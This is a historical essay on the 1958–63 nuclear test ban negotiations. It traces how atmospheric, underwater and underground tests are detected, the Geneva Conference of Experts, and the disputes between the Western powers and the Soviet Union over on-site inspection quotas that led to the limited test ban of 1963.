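# The 1958–63 nuclear inspection deadlock, the limited test ban, and agreements restricted to what can be verified

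## The test ban talks of 1958–63 and how nuclear tests are detected

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a comprehensive test ban, which would have prohibited nuclear explosions in every environment, including underground. They failed to agree on one, largely because of a dispute over on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors would visit the place of a suspicious event. By February 1963 the gap looked small. The United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, according to a chronology in TIME, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. That summer the three governments gave up on the full ban and negotiated a narrower one in twelve days. The limited test ban, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It does not ban underground tests,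 which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's history of the treaty.

### Why governments wanted a ban

Fallout made testing a public issue. A nuclear explosion near the ground lifts radioactive material into the air, and wind and rain bring it down, sometimes far away. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. The most notorious was Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the South Pacific on 28 February 1954. Its designers expected a yield, or explosive energy, of 8 megatons, but it reached 15, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (A megaton is a thousand kilotons, or the energy of a million tons of TNT.) An American military analysis three months later found that such a burst contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough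 to endanger human life. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them.

Fallout also travelled much further in smaller doses. In 1959 it turned up in milk and wheat from the northern part of the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in the food supply. The size of the harm is still uncertain. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

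A ban on tests in the open air would have dealt with most of the fallout, since a well-contained underground explosion keeps its debris in the rock. But two other motives for a test ban applied to underground tests as well.

One reason for a ban was to slow the arms race, since weapons designers on both sides relied on tests to develop new warheads. President Eisenhower complained in August 1958 that the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to go on testing, offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". The United States also had some self-interest in a ban. A government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that spring that the country would lead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, and a ban would help it keep the lead.

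The other was the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Soviet diplomats had argued since the mid-1950s that a state without the bomb could not develop one without testing, and State Department analysts thought they probably meant it. The Soviet government worried most about West Germany, while the US government worried most about China. By 1961 only four countries had tested a weapon, and France was the fourth. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard".

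### What a nuclear explosion gives off

Whether anyone could police a test ban depended on how well distant observers could detect and identify nuclear tests. Detection means noticing that something happened, and identification means telling whether it was an explosion or a natural event. An instrument can be very good at detecting events but poor at identifying them.

An explosion in the air is the easiest case because it gives off several kinds of signal at once. Herbert Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the 1958 scientific talks for readers in American intelligence, goes through what scientists then thought each was worth:

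- The pressure wave is a very low sound. With enough listening posts it gives away a one-kiloton explosion at heights of up to 30 kilometres, perhaps 50. Meteor falls and volcanic eruptions occasionally produce something similar.
- Gamma rays from the explosion set off a radio pulse, which carries a long way. Beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from a lightning flash.
- Radioactive debris drifts on the wind. Ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart can collect it 5 to 20 days after a one-kiloton explosion below 10 kilometres. Aircraft can collect it within two to five days and fix the time and place much better.

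Natural events can produce sound and radio signals like those of a nuclear test, but not the same radioactive debris. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the standard history of the talks, call this debris the only incontrovertible evidence of a nuclear explosion. It also crosses borders, so a government can often collect it without entering the country that tested.

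Underwater explosions are also detected mainly by sound, which travels so well through the sea that instruments can detect even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. Undersea disturbances can make the recordings hard to interpret, but a sample of radioactive water can again confirm a nuclear test.

At very high altitudes and in space, there is little or no air to carry a pressure wave, and debris may not come down for a long time, so detection has to rely on radiation and light. In theory, gamma rays and neutrons from an explosion would reach detectors on a satellite hundreds of thousands of kilometres away, and observers on the ground might see the upper atmosphere glow if the sky was clear. In the summer of 1958, these expectations were based almost entirely on calculation. Neither side reported any experience of detecting explosions above 30 kilometres, and the first artificial satellite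 had been launched only the previous October.

A deep underground explosion sends no flash, radio pulse or sound wave into the air, and its debris stays in a small volume far below the surface. Only its seismic waves travel any distance. Earthquakes are common and also make seismic waves, so an underground test is the only kind that could be mistaken from a distance for an ordinary natural event, with no second signal to check against.

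Seismologists had one accepted way of telling explosions from earthquakes, the direction of the first motion. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every seismometer is a push. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. One clear pull is enough to show that an event was an earthquake. Pushes alone do not prove an explosion, because the stations that would have recorded a pull may be missing, or the signal there may be too weak to read above the background noise. The method could therefore identify a large share of earthquakes, but every other detected event remained unidentified.

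To resolve such a case, inspectors would have to visit the area indicated by the seismic signals and search for recent mine shafts, tunnels, excavations or supplies needed for a test. If suspicion was strong and the location precise, they might drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought inspection would be very difficult even with full access, though easier in uninhabited areas, where any sign of human activity would stand out.

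### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was suspending its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were not ready to do so, but they got the Soviet Union to agree to a meeting of scientists on whether a ban could work. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Western team, and Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation.

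The American scientists arrived with hardly any instructions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told them to treat the job as purely technical, but nobody had told them how much risk of an undetected test the United States would accept. The design of a monitoring network depends on how much risk is acceptable, which, as Jacobson and Stein point out, is not a technical question. The evidence was also thin, because estimates of the seismic signal from underground explosions of different yields were all extrapolated from a single nuclear test, Rainier, which the United States had fired in Nevada in September 1957.

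The experts based their plans on control posts, which were staffed monitoring stations on the territory of the treaty's parties. The number of posts needed depended mostly on underground tests, because seismic identification works over shorter distances than detecting sound. They discussed three designs.

| Design | Control posts | Estimated performance on underground events |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, identifies 5 percent of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50 percent at 5 kilotons and 90 percent at 20 kilotons |
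| First Western calculation | about 650 | Identifies 90 percent of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| Agreed network | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 on ships | Recognises as natural about 90 percent of continental earthquakes with signals equal to 5 kilotons, and a small percentage at 1 kiloton |

The Soviet team seems to have spaced its posts by the range of the sound method and counted on existing seismic stations to fill the gaps. Western scientists objected that a cheating government could falsify its own stations' records, for example by switching a few wires on a seismometer so that a push was recorded as a pull. They insisted that at least five posts in the international network should record a clear first motion from any event. For one-kiloton explosions, that rule required 650 posts, which Fedorov made clear was unacceptable. On 5 August, the British scientist William Penney presented a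 compromise that kept the rule but relaxed the target to about five kilotons. Fisk tried to find out whether Washington considered this an acceptable risk but got no assurance. He also suggested a report that listed all three designs with their strengths and limits, but Fedorov would sign only a report with a single design. On 11 August the two sides settled on Penney's.

For the agreed network, the experts recommended 160 to 170 posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten more on ships, for a total of 170 to 180. Accounts differ on the total mainly because of the ships. Burr and Montford give 170, while TIME, describing the later Western draft treaty, gave 180, with 19 in the Soviet Union and 16 on American territory. The land posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 kilometres apart elsewhere, each with some 30 specialists and support staff.

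Accounts of the conference often misstate the 90 percent figure. Burr and Montford, for instance, write that the network would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The experts' report, as quoted by Jacobson and Stein, instead estimates that the network would recognise as natural 90 percent of earthquakes of five-kiloton size. The experts expected the rest, 20 to 100 a year, to stay unidentified. A real five-kiloton test would normally be among the unidentified events, because no station would record the pull that marks an earthquake. The 90 percent therefore measures how far the network could reduce the number of suspicious events among which a test might hide. It is not the chance of catching a test, which would depend on what inspectors did about the events that remained. The number of unidentified events rose quickly below five kilotons.

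Scoville still believed that the system would deter cheating, at least above one kiloton, if inspectors could visit the unidentified events of five kilotons or more and a random selection of the smaller ones. He also left with a better opinion of Soviet intentions. Many in the American delegation had suspected the Soviets of planning to test in secret while the West stopped, but the Soviet scientists had pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, which a country planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. They also made concessions that were awkward for a closed country, accepting 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, air-sampling flights over national territory in the host country's aircraft with foreign observers on board, and, late in the conference, inspection in principle.

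The experts accepted on-site inspection in very few words. They wrote that when the control posts detected an event that the international control organ could not identify and that might be a nuclear explosion, the organ "can send an inspection group" to the site. One could read this clause as requiring an inspection of every unidentified event or only as permitting one. The experts did not say who within the organ would decide, by what vote, or whether a government could refuse. The Western side had at first wanted automatic rules, under which any unexplained signal above a given size would trigger a visit, but Soviet objections and a shortage of time and data kept it from working out the details.

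The scientists also left open who would staff the control posts. Fedorov suggested that one or two people from the other side would be enough to keep a post's staff honest. The Western scientists refused to discuss this because it was a political matter, and the report gave only the number of staff. By February 1959 the diplomats were stuck on this question. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a press report from the talks, the Soviet delegation wanted citizens of the host country to run the posts, while the Western powers wanted international crews.

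Little of this was visible in August 1958. The experts' closing communiqué called a "workable and effective" control system technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations", and most people probably took it to mean that scientists had solved the problem of control. The full findings, 53 pages in the UN's *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958), came out several days later. Within months, new American test data put the seismic estimates in dispute. By then Eisenhower had already responded to the conference by offering, on 22 August, to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same, and to open negotiations on a permanent ban.

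### Timeline, 1958–63

- 31 October 1958: the test ban negotiations open in Geneva.
- November 1958: a moratorium on testing by the three powers begins.
- 1 May 1960: Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Soviet territory.
- 1 September 1961: the Soviet Union resumes testing and the moratorium ends. The United States resumes underground tests in the same month.
- 25 April 1962: the United States resumes atmospheric tests.
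- October 1962: the Cuban missile crisis.
- 25 July 1963: negotiators in Moscow initial the limited test ban.
- 5 August 1963: the three governments sign it.

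## The Western case for a fixed number of inspections

The United States and Britain argued that seismic monitoring could detect an underground event without identifying it as an explosion or an earthquake. Unless inspectors could visit the sites of doubtful events, a government could test underground and claim the result was an earthquake.

David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, made this argument to Soviet negotiators on 22 January 1963. He said that Britain knew of no seismologist, Western or Soviet, who thought national networks could identify every event. Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, answered that the United States had registered every test on Soviet territory. Ormsby-Gore replied, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*, that this did not prove much. The Soviet underground explosion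 that the West had detected had a yield of about 50 kilotons, and scientists had known since 1958 that they could detect one of that size. The two sides were arguing about explosions below five or even two kilotons, and British scientists could not classify every event even above magnitude 4.0. (Magnitude measures the strength of a seismic event. In 1960 American officials equated 4.75 with a yield of about 20 kilotons.)

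The 1958 experts had not settled who would decide whether an inspection took place. In the first months of the talks, the Soviet delegation wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections, which a country that had just tested in secret would have every reason to use. In a letter to Eisenhower on 15 May 1959, Khrushchev proposed that the governments fix the number of inspections in advance so that nobody would have to vote on each one. Burr and Montford note that he named no figure, but he thought that "no large number would be necessary" because the possibility of an inspection would have a "sobering effect".

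An inspection quota of this kind suited the Western governments only if they had a right to every inspection in it. Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation in 1961 and 1962, contrasted the "obligatory" inspections he had asked for with the "invitational" ones the Soviet Union seemed to have in mind (Dean 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). If the host country could decline to invite inspectors, it would still have a veto.

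### Deterrence as the standard

The United States also had to decide how good a system it needed, since inspectors could not visit every doubtful event. Senior officials discussed this on 26 March 1959 in the Committee of Principals, the group that coordinated American arms control policy. Christian Herter, acting Secretary of State while Dulles was in hospital, reported Eisenhower's view that any detection system would be imperfect, but that the United States should be ready to sign if the Soviet Union gave up the veto. It needed to be sure only of "a reasonable level of deterrence", in the words of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

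This worried John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who called it a new concept. James Wadsworth, who was negotiating in Geneva, and Philip Farley of the State Department disagreed. They said that deterrence had been part of the government's thinking since the talks began, and that officials had always recognised that they could not achieve perfection. McCone was not persuaded. The Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* summarises a letter he sent Herter in early April, arguing that the United States should not accept a system that only deterred testing.

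McCone considered a system that could miss a test inadequate, whereas Eisenhower judged a system by what a Soviet official planning a secret test would expect to happen. That official would not know which events the other side would choose to inspect. He would also need more than one explosion, because a single small test would teach weapons designers little, and each further test would increase the risk of exposure.

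William Foster, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Kennedy, relied on this reasoning in February 1963. He told McCone, by then director of the CIA, that the Soviet Union could probably conduct one small test or perhaps a few undetected, but that a series large enough to be useful could be discovered, as McCone recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued similarly at a meeting with Kennedy on 18 February. With about 60 suspicious events a year, he thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability "to foreclose a significant test". McCone's handwritten notes of that meeting, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), do not include a calculation of the probability.

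McNamara also thought officials should compare an imperfect treaty with no treaty at all. He told the Principals in April 1963 that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one, since other countries would be free to test if there were no ban.

### From 100 inspections to 20

In June 1959, officials inside the American government discussed the first large number, a "budget of 100 inspections per year". They thought it would give a high probability of catching any violation, and some thought fewer would be enough. McCone objected that 100 inspections would cover every event above five kilotons but only about 5 percent of the smaller ones.

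His objection assumed that inspectors would have little idea where to look among the small events. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for the White House science adviser, was more hopeful. He reported that the statistician John Tukey was developing ways to choose events that would make the most of a limited number of inspections, and that intelligence could help. Allen Dulles, then director of the CIA, thought it relatively easy to spot the earth-moving that an underground test required, but Thomas Gates of the Defense Department was less sure.

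The proposed number of inspections fell to 20 in 1960 mainly because the United States stopped trying to cover small explosions. In February it proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. In May the Principals agreed to ask to inspect 20 percent of the unidentified events above that threshold, or about 20 a year, which implies they expected about 100 such events. The Soviet Union rejected 20 that summer and offered three.

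American officials presented their figure as a scientific one. A background paper from this period, in an archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD, rejected a quota "based on a purely political decision" and insisted on "scientific facts and detection capabilities". Scientists could estimate how many events would stay unidentified, but whether inspectors should visit a fifth of them or a third depended on how much risk each government would accept. Foster conceded this in January 1963, when the Soviet negotiator Fedorenko asked him for specific values. He doubted that an exact quantitative relationship existed and said that political judgments came into play, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

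### One inspection for every five events

In 1961 the Kennedy administration turned the 20 percent into a sliding scale. Dean later described the version he had explained to Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. It allowed one inspection for every five unidentified events in the Soviet Union, up to a maximum of 20 inspections at 100 events. Soviet scientists had said that no more than 60 events a year would stay unidentified, which would give at most 12 inspections, while American scientists expected many more events.

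For a number of unidentified events *N* between 60 and 100, the quota is therefore 12 + (*N* − 60)/5, or *N*/5. A year with 75 events would give 15 inspections. A year with 40 would give 12, nearly one for every three events, and a year with 150 would give 20, fewer than one for every seven.

Dean's instructions of March 1961, in the Office of the Historian's *Nusup 1083 to Geneva, March 15*, had authorised a slightly lower scale as a fallback. It began at ten inspections, added one for every five events above 50, and also stopped at 20. Between their minimum and maximum, both scales allow one inspection for every five events, and they differ only in the minimum.

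The scale was attractive because the two sides could sign without first agreeing about Soviet earthquakes. If the Soviet scientists were right, their government would have to accept only 12 visits. The delegation also had instructions to point out that the scale kept the advantage of a fixed number, which the Soviet side wanted, while adjusting it to the events that actually occurred.

The Soviet Union did not accept the offer, and in November 1961 it proposed a treaty with no inspections. The United States then stopped naming numbers for a time. Kennedy said at a press conference on 1 August 1962 that the Soviet Union first had to accept the principle of on-site inspection, and that scientific information would then help the governments settle on a number. The draft treaty that the United States and Britain presented on 27 August therefore left the number blank. Foster later quoted Kennedy's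 explanation to the Soviet side, as recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 31*.

Dean named a figure again in November 1962, the day after the American midterm elections. (What he had said in an earlier conversation became a separate dispute.) Kuznetsov wanted two or three inspections, and Dean told him the United States could come down from 12 to about eight to ten. He gave two reasons for the reduction. Vela, an American research programme, had lowered the estimate of unidentified events, and the scientific criteria in the new draft treaty would rule out many natural events.

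In February 1963 Foster estimated that there were 40 or 50 unidentified events a year. Inspecting one in five would again mean eight to ten inspections a year, even though the draft treaty no longer exempted small explosions. The one-in-five rule therefore fits the American figures from 1960 to the end of 1962, as the table shows, but not the offer of seven inspections that followed in February 1963.

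| Date | Inspections a year | Unidentified events a year | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | about 20 | about 100 | 20 percent |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 60 to 100 | 20 percent |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 40 to 50, by Foster's later estimate | 20 percent |
| February 1963 | 7 | 40 to 50 (Foster) or about 60 (McNamara) | 12 to 18 percent |
| Kennedy's private minimum | 5 | 40 to 50 (Foster) or about 60 (McNamara) | 8 to 13 percent |

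Kennedy was ready to go below seven inspections. Burr and Montford report that he had authorised Foster to settle for five in the January talks, and that he would consider six or five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work. Foster told McCone on 6 February that six would be acceptable.

Foster had an argument for a number this low. He thought American intelligence could explain perhaps half of the 40 or 50 unidentified events, so five inspections would cover at least one in five of the remaining 20 to 25. But he was relying mostly on intercepted communications, and McCone pointed out that the Soviet Union could cut these off entirely by building land lines.

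### The inspection held in reserve

Dean also objected to a quota of two or three because a state that used its last inspection in June could not check anything until the new year, and the other side would know it. The first state would therefore always have to hold one inspection back. Dean told Kuznetsov that two or three inspections would "really" amount to one, because the first use would also start a great debate about whether the United States could use the rest. Foster argued more modestly in January 1963 that, with a quota of three, the United States would have to keep one inspection until almost the end of the year, which left two for the other months.

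Foster's version is easier to defend, since Dean's depended on a guess about how the Soviet government would behave after the first visit. Holding back one inspection ties up a third of a quota of three and a seventh of a quota of seven, but only a twentieth of a quota of 20.

The state could still use its reserve in December, but only on a recent event. Under the timetable that the United States drew up in February 1963, the inspecting state had at most 74 days after an event to request an inspection. An inspection saved until the end of December could therefore be used on a suspicious event from mid-October or later, but not on one from March that the state had let pass to keep its reserve.

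### What an inspection would have involved

Foster thought the number meant little until the two sides had agreed on what an inspection was. On 22 January he told the Soviet negotiators that there might be some number "x" both could accept, but that it would have no value if the inspections could not take place. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet disarmament negotiator, replied that his side had no "x" and wanted to settle the number before the procedure.

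The United States was not fully ready to discuss the procedure either. Foster had given the Soviet side an outline in January, but Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, complained in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the government had no clear position on many important points, including the size of the area, the size and nationality of the team, the time limits, and whether the host country could exclude sensitive sites.

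Six days later the government had answers to most of these questions. *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18* (Office of the Historian) sent them to the delegation with the offer of seven inspections, which depended on Soviet acceptance of the procedure. The same rules would apply in reverse to an event in the United States or Britain, but for an event in the Soviet Union the steps were as follows.

1. Within 60 days of the event, the United States and Britain submit seismic data to an international commission. The data must include clear arrival times from four stations, which fix the location, and a statement that the treaty's criteria do not show the event to be natural.
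2. The Soviet Union has seven days to supply any further information, including recordings from unmanned seismic stations.
3. The United States and Britain have seven days to decide whether to inspect. If they do, they describe the area and say how the team will reach the port of entry.
4. The Soviet Union has five days to announce its arrangements for receiving the team, which travels to the site in Soviet transport.
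5. The team has up to six weeks to search the surface, including by low-level helicopter flights. If it wants to drill, it must say so within five weeks and have the equipment on site by the end of the sixth.
6. The team reports within 30 days of finishing.

If everyone took the full time allowed, the Soviet Union would announce its arrangements 79 days after the event. American officials were considering three to six months for drilling, so a difficult case could last most of a year.

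Under the February version, the United States and Britain would have chosen which events to inspect, using their own data. Foster's January outline had included a check on their choice, requiring an official of the international control system to certify first that an event was eligible under fixed criteria. These mainly concerned how well the instruments had located the event, but they would also have eliminated many earthquakes that were very deep, under the deep ocean, or part of a series of foreshocks and aftershocks.

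The size of the search area depended on how precisely seismometers could locate an event. Scoville reported that the experts in 1958 expected to locate a five-kiloton event within a radius of about five miles, a circle of roughly 200 square kilometres. The Soviet Union later proposed that inspectors could visit only events whose location could be narrowed to an area of that size, which would have ruled out inspecting any event located less precisely. The United States rejected the proposal as technically unsound.

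The American proposal of 1961 set the inspection area at 200 or 500 square kilometres and assumed that the Soviet Union would have 19 internationally staffed control posts. By January 1963 the United States had given up those posts in favour of national networks and a few unmanned stations, and it asked for 700 to 800 square kilometres. Fedorenko complained that it was retreating from its earlier position. Foster answered that having fewer stations close to an event made its location less certain, so the larger area resulted from meeting Soviet wishes about the posts. In February, after re-examining the technical problem, the United States returned to a maximum of 500 square kilometres, in the shape of an ellipse up to 30 kilometres long and, at that length, about 21 wide.

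The 20-member team would have had 14 American or British technicians and six people from countries outside both alliances. An American or British national would have led it, and the Soviet Union could have sent 20 observers. Drilling would have required extra people. In one respect, these terms were harder for the Soviet Union than those of 1961, when the United States offered to fill half of each team with people from neutral countries. The draft treaty of August 1962 had gone further and let the control system's executive officer choose an international team from any country except the host.

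The inspection terms also gave Soviet secrets some protection. The Soviet government could close a building to the inspectors if it explained in a report that the building was a sensitive defence installation, though abusing this right would violate the treaty. Soviet transport would limit what the team could see on its way to the site. Wiesner had asked whether closing a building would affect the quota, but the February instructions did not settle whether the United States could replace an inspection blocked in this way.

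The same instructions asked for seven unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory, down from ten in January. Foster saw the stations and the inspections as parts of one system. Better recordings would leave fewer events unidentified and could shrink the area that inspectors had to search, so he would not discuss the quota by itself.

### British and American differences

Britain agreed that a comprehensive test ban needed inspections but was usually willing to accept fewer than the United States was. In November 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe warned Herter that he expected the British to "settle for substantially less than we will", because they saw any controls that the Soviet Union accepted as a bonus. When new American data cast doubt on the experts' estimates, Macmillan urged Eisenhower in March 1959 not to bring the technical problem into the talks. He thought that if the negotiations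 had to fail, they should fail over the Soviet veto.

Macmillan also objected to leaving underground tests out of a treaty, because countries without nuclear weapons could use such tests to develop them. He was willing to accept a less demanding inspection system to get a complete ban.

These differences made the Americans uneasy. After meeting Macmillan in March 1960, Eisenhower was relieved that their views were close. Kohler recorded in *Memorandum of Discussion* that the president had feared Macmillan was coming to sell him "the full Russian line".

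In the spring of 1962 Britain put forward its own proposal in Geneva, with fewer inspections than the American plan. Kennedy feared that if he rejected it the United States would appear to have ruined a chance of agreement. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he considered going along with the British and letting Moscow take the blame, because he also expected the Soviet Union to refuse any plan with inspections, which it did.

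By the following January the two governments were presenting the same case. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* recounts that Macmillan had asked to join the private talks between Foster and the Soviet negotiators, and that the Soviet side agreed after the fourth meeting. Ormsby-Gore then defended the Western position on inspections alongside Foster. He was still looking for a compromise in June 1963. At the end of that month the British and Americans agreed to begin the coming Moscow talks with the principle of inspection and safeguards against espionage, and to avoid numbers at first.

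## The Soviet case against inspection

The Soviet government argued that a test ban did not need foreign inspectors, because each country could monitor the others with instruments on its own territory. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a private letter of 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) pointed out that the United States already accepted such national monitoring for tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained in dispute, and he wrote that only the Americans doubted that national monitoring was enough for them. He expected American scientists to agree with him within five years.

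Soviet diplomats produced little evidence that national stations could identify nuclear tests. When Dean asked Kuznetsov for scientific evidence in November 1962, Kuznetsov answered that it would only prolong the discussion. But the Soviet side had some reason to distrust American seismology. In January 1959 the United States announced that new test data showed far more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions than the experts had assumed. The Soviet delegation called this a "diversion" and refused to discuss it. Burr and Montford write that the American estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was much too high, that the Soviet side had been right to challenge it, and that secrecy hid the error for several years. When the Vela research programme lowered the estimate in 1962, Soviet negotiators took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary, but American officials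 thought some were still needed.

Khrushchev also believed that a few inspections would deter cheating as well as many would, which is what he meant in 1959 when he spoke of their "sobering effect". He rejected any fixed ratio of inspections to unidentified events, such as the American ratio of one to five. On 7 January 1963 he told Kennedy that "in general, inspection is not necessary" and that he was offering two or three a year only to reach agreement, according to a note published with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

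This helps to explain why Soviet negotiators would not discuss how inspections would work. If inspections had no technical purpose, they were simply a concession made to get a treaty, and the number of earthquakes was no reason to concede more. In January 1963 the Americans hinted that they could be more flexible about the number of inspections if they knew what inspectors would be free to do. James Goodby, who worked on the talks for the American side, recalled in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of interviews with diplomats, that the Soviets would not go beyond three ("Three was it").

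### Espionage and Soviet weakness

The Soviet government also objected that inspectors would spy. It said in November 1961 that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. A year later Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy premier, objected to staffed control posts for the same reason. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, that the scientists who asked for inspections worked for governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR".

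Khrushchev could point to real cases of Western spying. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had given the United States and Britain important information about Soviet strategic forces. Khrushchev was also still angry about the U-2 affair. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that sending the plane across the border had been essentially an act of war.

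In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, Khrushchev wrote that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." In September 1961, however, Thompson reported that Khrushchev had privately claimed the two countries were "substantially equal in our ability to damage each other".

A weaker country has more to gain from this kind of secrecy. An opponent that overestimates the weaker country's forces will be more careful. If those forces are small, an opponent that knows where they all are might hope to destroy them in one attack. Khrushchev came close to saying this to Thompson in July 1962, when they discussed an American proposal to inspect disarmament zone by zone. According to the Office of the Historian, he said that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans could easily arrange to inspect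 them all.

He added that the Americans already knew where the bases were, so he was not only protecting their locations. The photographs he had seen showed airfields and factories but not what they were for, which a visitor on the ground might have found out. Soviet inspectors would have learned less in the United States because it was a much more open country.

Some American officials did hope that inspection would open up the Soviet Union. At a White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed how important it was to the "Free World" to get "qualified observers within the USSR". Burr and Montford believe this hope significantly influenced American policy and conclude that Khrushchev's suspicions were "not completely off the mark". The meeting was private, so it cannot have caused those suspicions, but it shows they had some basis. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in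 December 1962 that he would not let inspections become mixed up with any wish for other information about the Soviet Union.

Some Western observers thought the Soviet Union refused inspectors because it planned to cheat. John Trattner, who reported on the talks for the Voice of America, thought it hoped for a treaty with sham inspections that would let it go on testing undetected. Soviet behavior during the moratorium provides little evidence for this. When the Soviet Union wanted to test again in 1961, it announced the decision a day in advance and then tested in the atmosphere, where everyone could detect it. That does not prove it would have kept a treaty, but Khrushchev had a strong reason to keep inspectors out even if he never meant to test in secret.

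### From a veto to no inspections

The Soviet position on inspections changed several times between 1959 and 1963.

| Date | What the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|
| January 1959 | Inspections subject to a Soviet veto |
| May 1959 | A fixed number a year without a vote, but no figure |
| July 1960 | Three a year |
| November 1961 | None |
| September 1962 | None, but two or three unmanned seismic stations |
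| December 1962 | Two or three a year, and three unmanned stations |
| March 1963 | No increase on that offer |
| July 1963 | None |

In a letter of May 1959, Khrushchev proposed replacing the veto with a limit on the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would lose the right to refuse a particular visit, but it would know in advance how many to expect. For the next year it declined to name a number, because Khrushchev would discuss that only with the other heads of government. They were due to meet in Paris in May 1960, but the summit collapsed after the U-2 incident. In July the Soviet delegation in Geneva offered three "veto-free" inspections a year of any suspicious events.

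On 28 November 1961, a month after it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the Soviet Union withdrew this offer. It proposed instead a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country would monitor with its own instruments. It also proposed an indefinite moratorium on underground tests while the governments worked out a control system. Britain and the United States rejected the plan, which had no provision for inspection. The three-power talks in Geneva ended in January 1962, after 353 meetings.

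The 1961 proposal differed from the 1963 treaty mainly by including a moratorium on underground tests. Khrushchev argued in his letter of September 1962 that without one, governments would keep improving their weapons through underground testing, and a partial ban would give the public a "false impression" that the competition was ending. He warned that if the Americans tested underground, the Soviet Union would have to test as well, and would do so in the atmosphere. As a compromise, he suggested a five-year moratorium.

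Khrushchev thought that President Kennedy had already agreed in principle to a long moratorium on underground tests after an atmospheric ban. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had discussed the test ban privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues explain in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* that Soviet leaders apparently understood Robert Kennedy to have said the United States would accept such a moratorium. They add that a careless remark in a secret channel like this could easily cause a serious misunderstanding. President Kennedy rejected the five-year moratorium on 8 October in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He did not feel justified in asking the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the underground talks failed.

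### What Dean told Kuznetsov

A few weeks later, another informal conversation led to a longer dispute. On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He said he had changed his mind because, as he understood it, Dean had told Kuznetsov in New York on 30 October that the United States would accept two to four.

Kennedy replied on 28 December that there seemed to have been a misunderstanding. Dean had assured him that the only number he ever mentioned was between eight and ten. Kennedy had seen this as a large concession and had hoped that the Soviet Union would make an equal move from its old figure of two or three.

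Kuznetsov repeated the claim at the Geneva disarmament conference in February 1963, this time saying that Dean had offered three inspections and three unmanned stations. Dean then wrote his own account for Foster, recalling that Kuznetsov had asked in late October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections by invitation. Dean said he had answered "emphatically no", but had added that the Americans would be reasonable if the Soviet Union accepted obligatory inspections.

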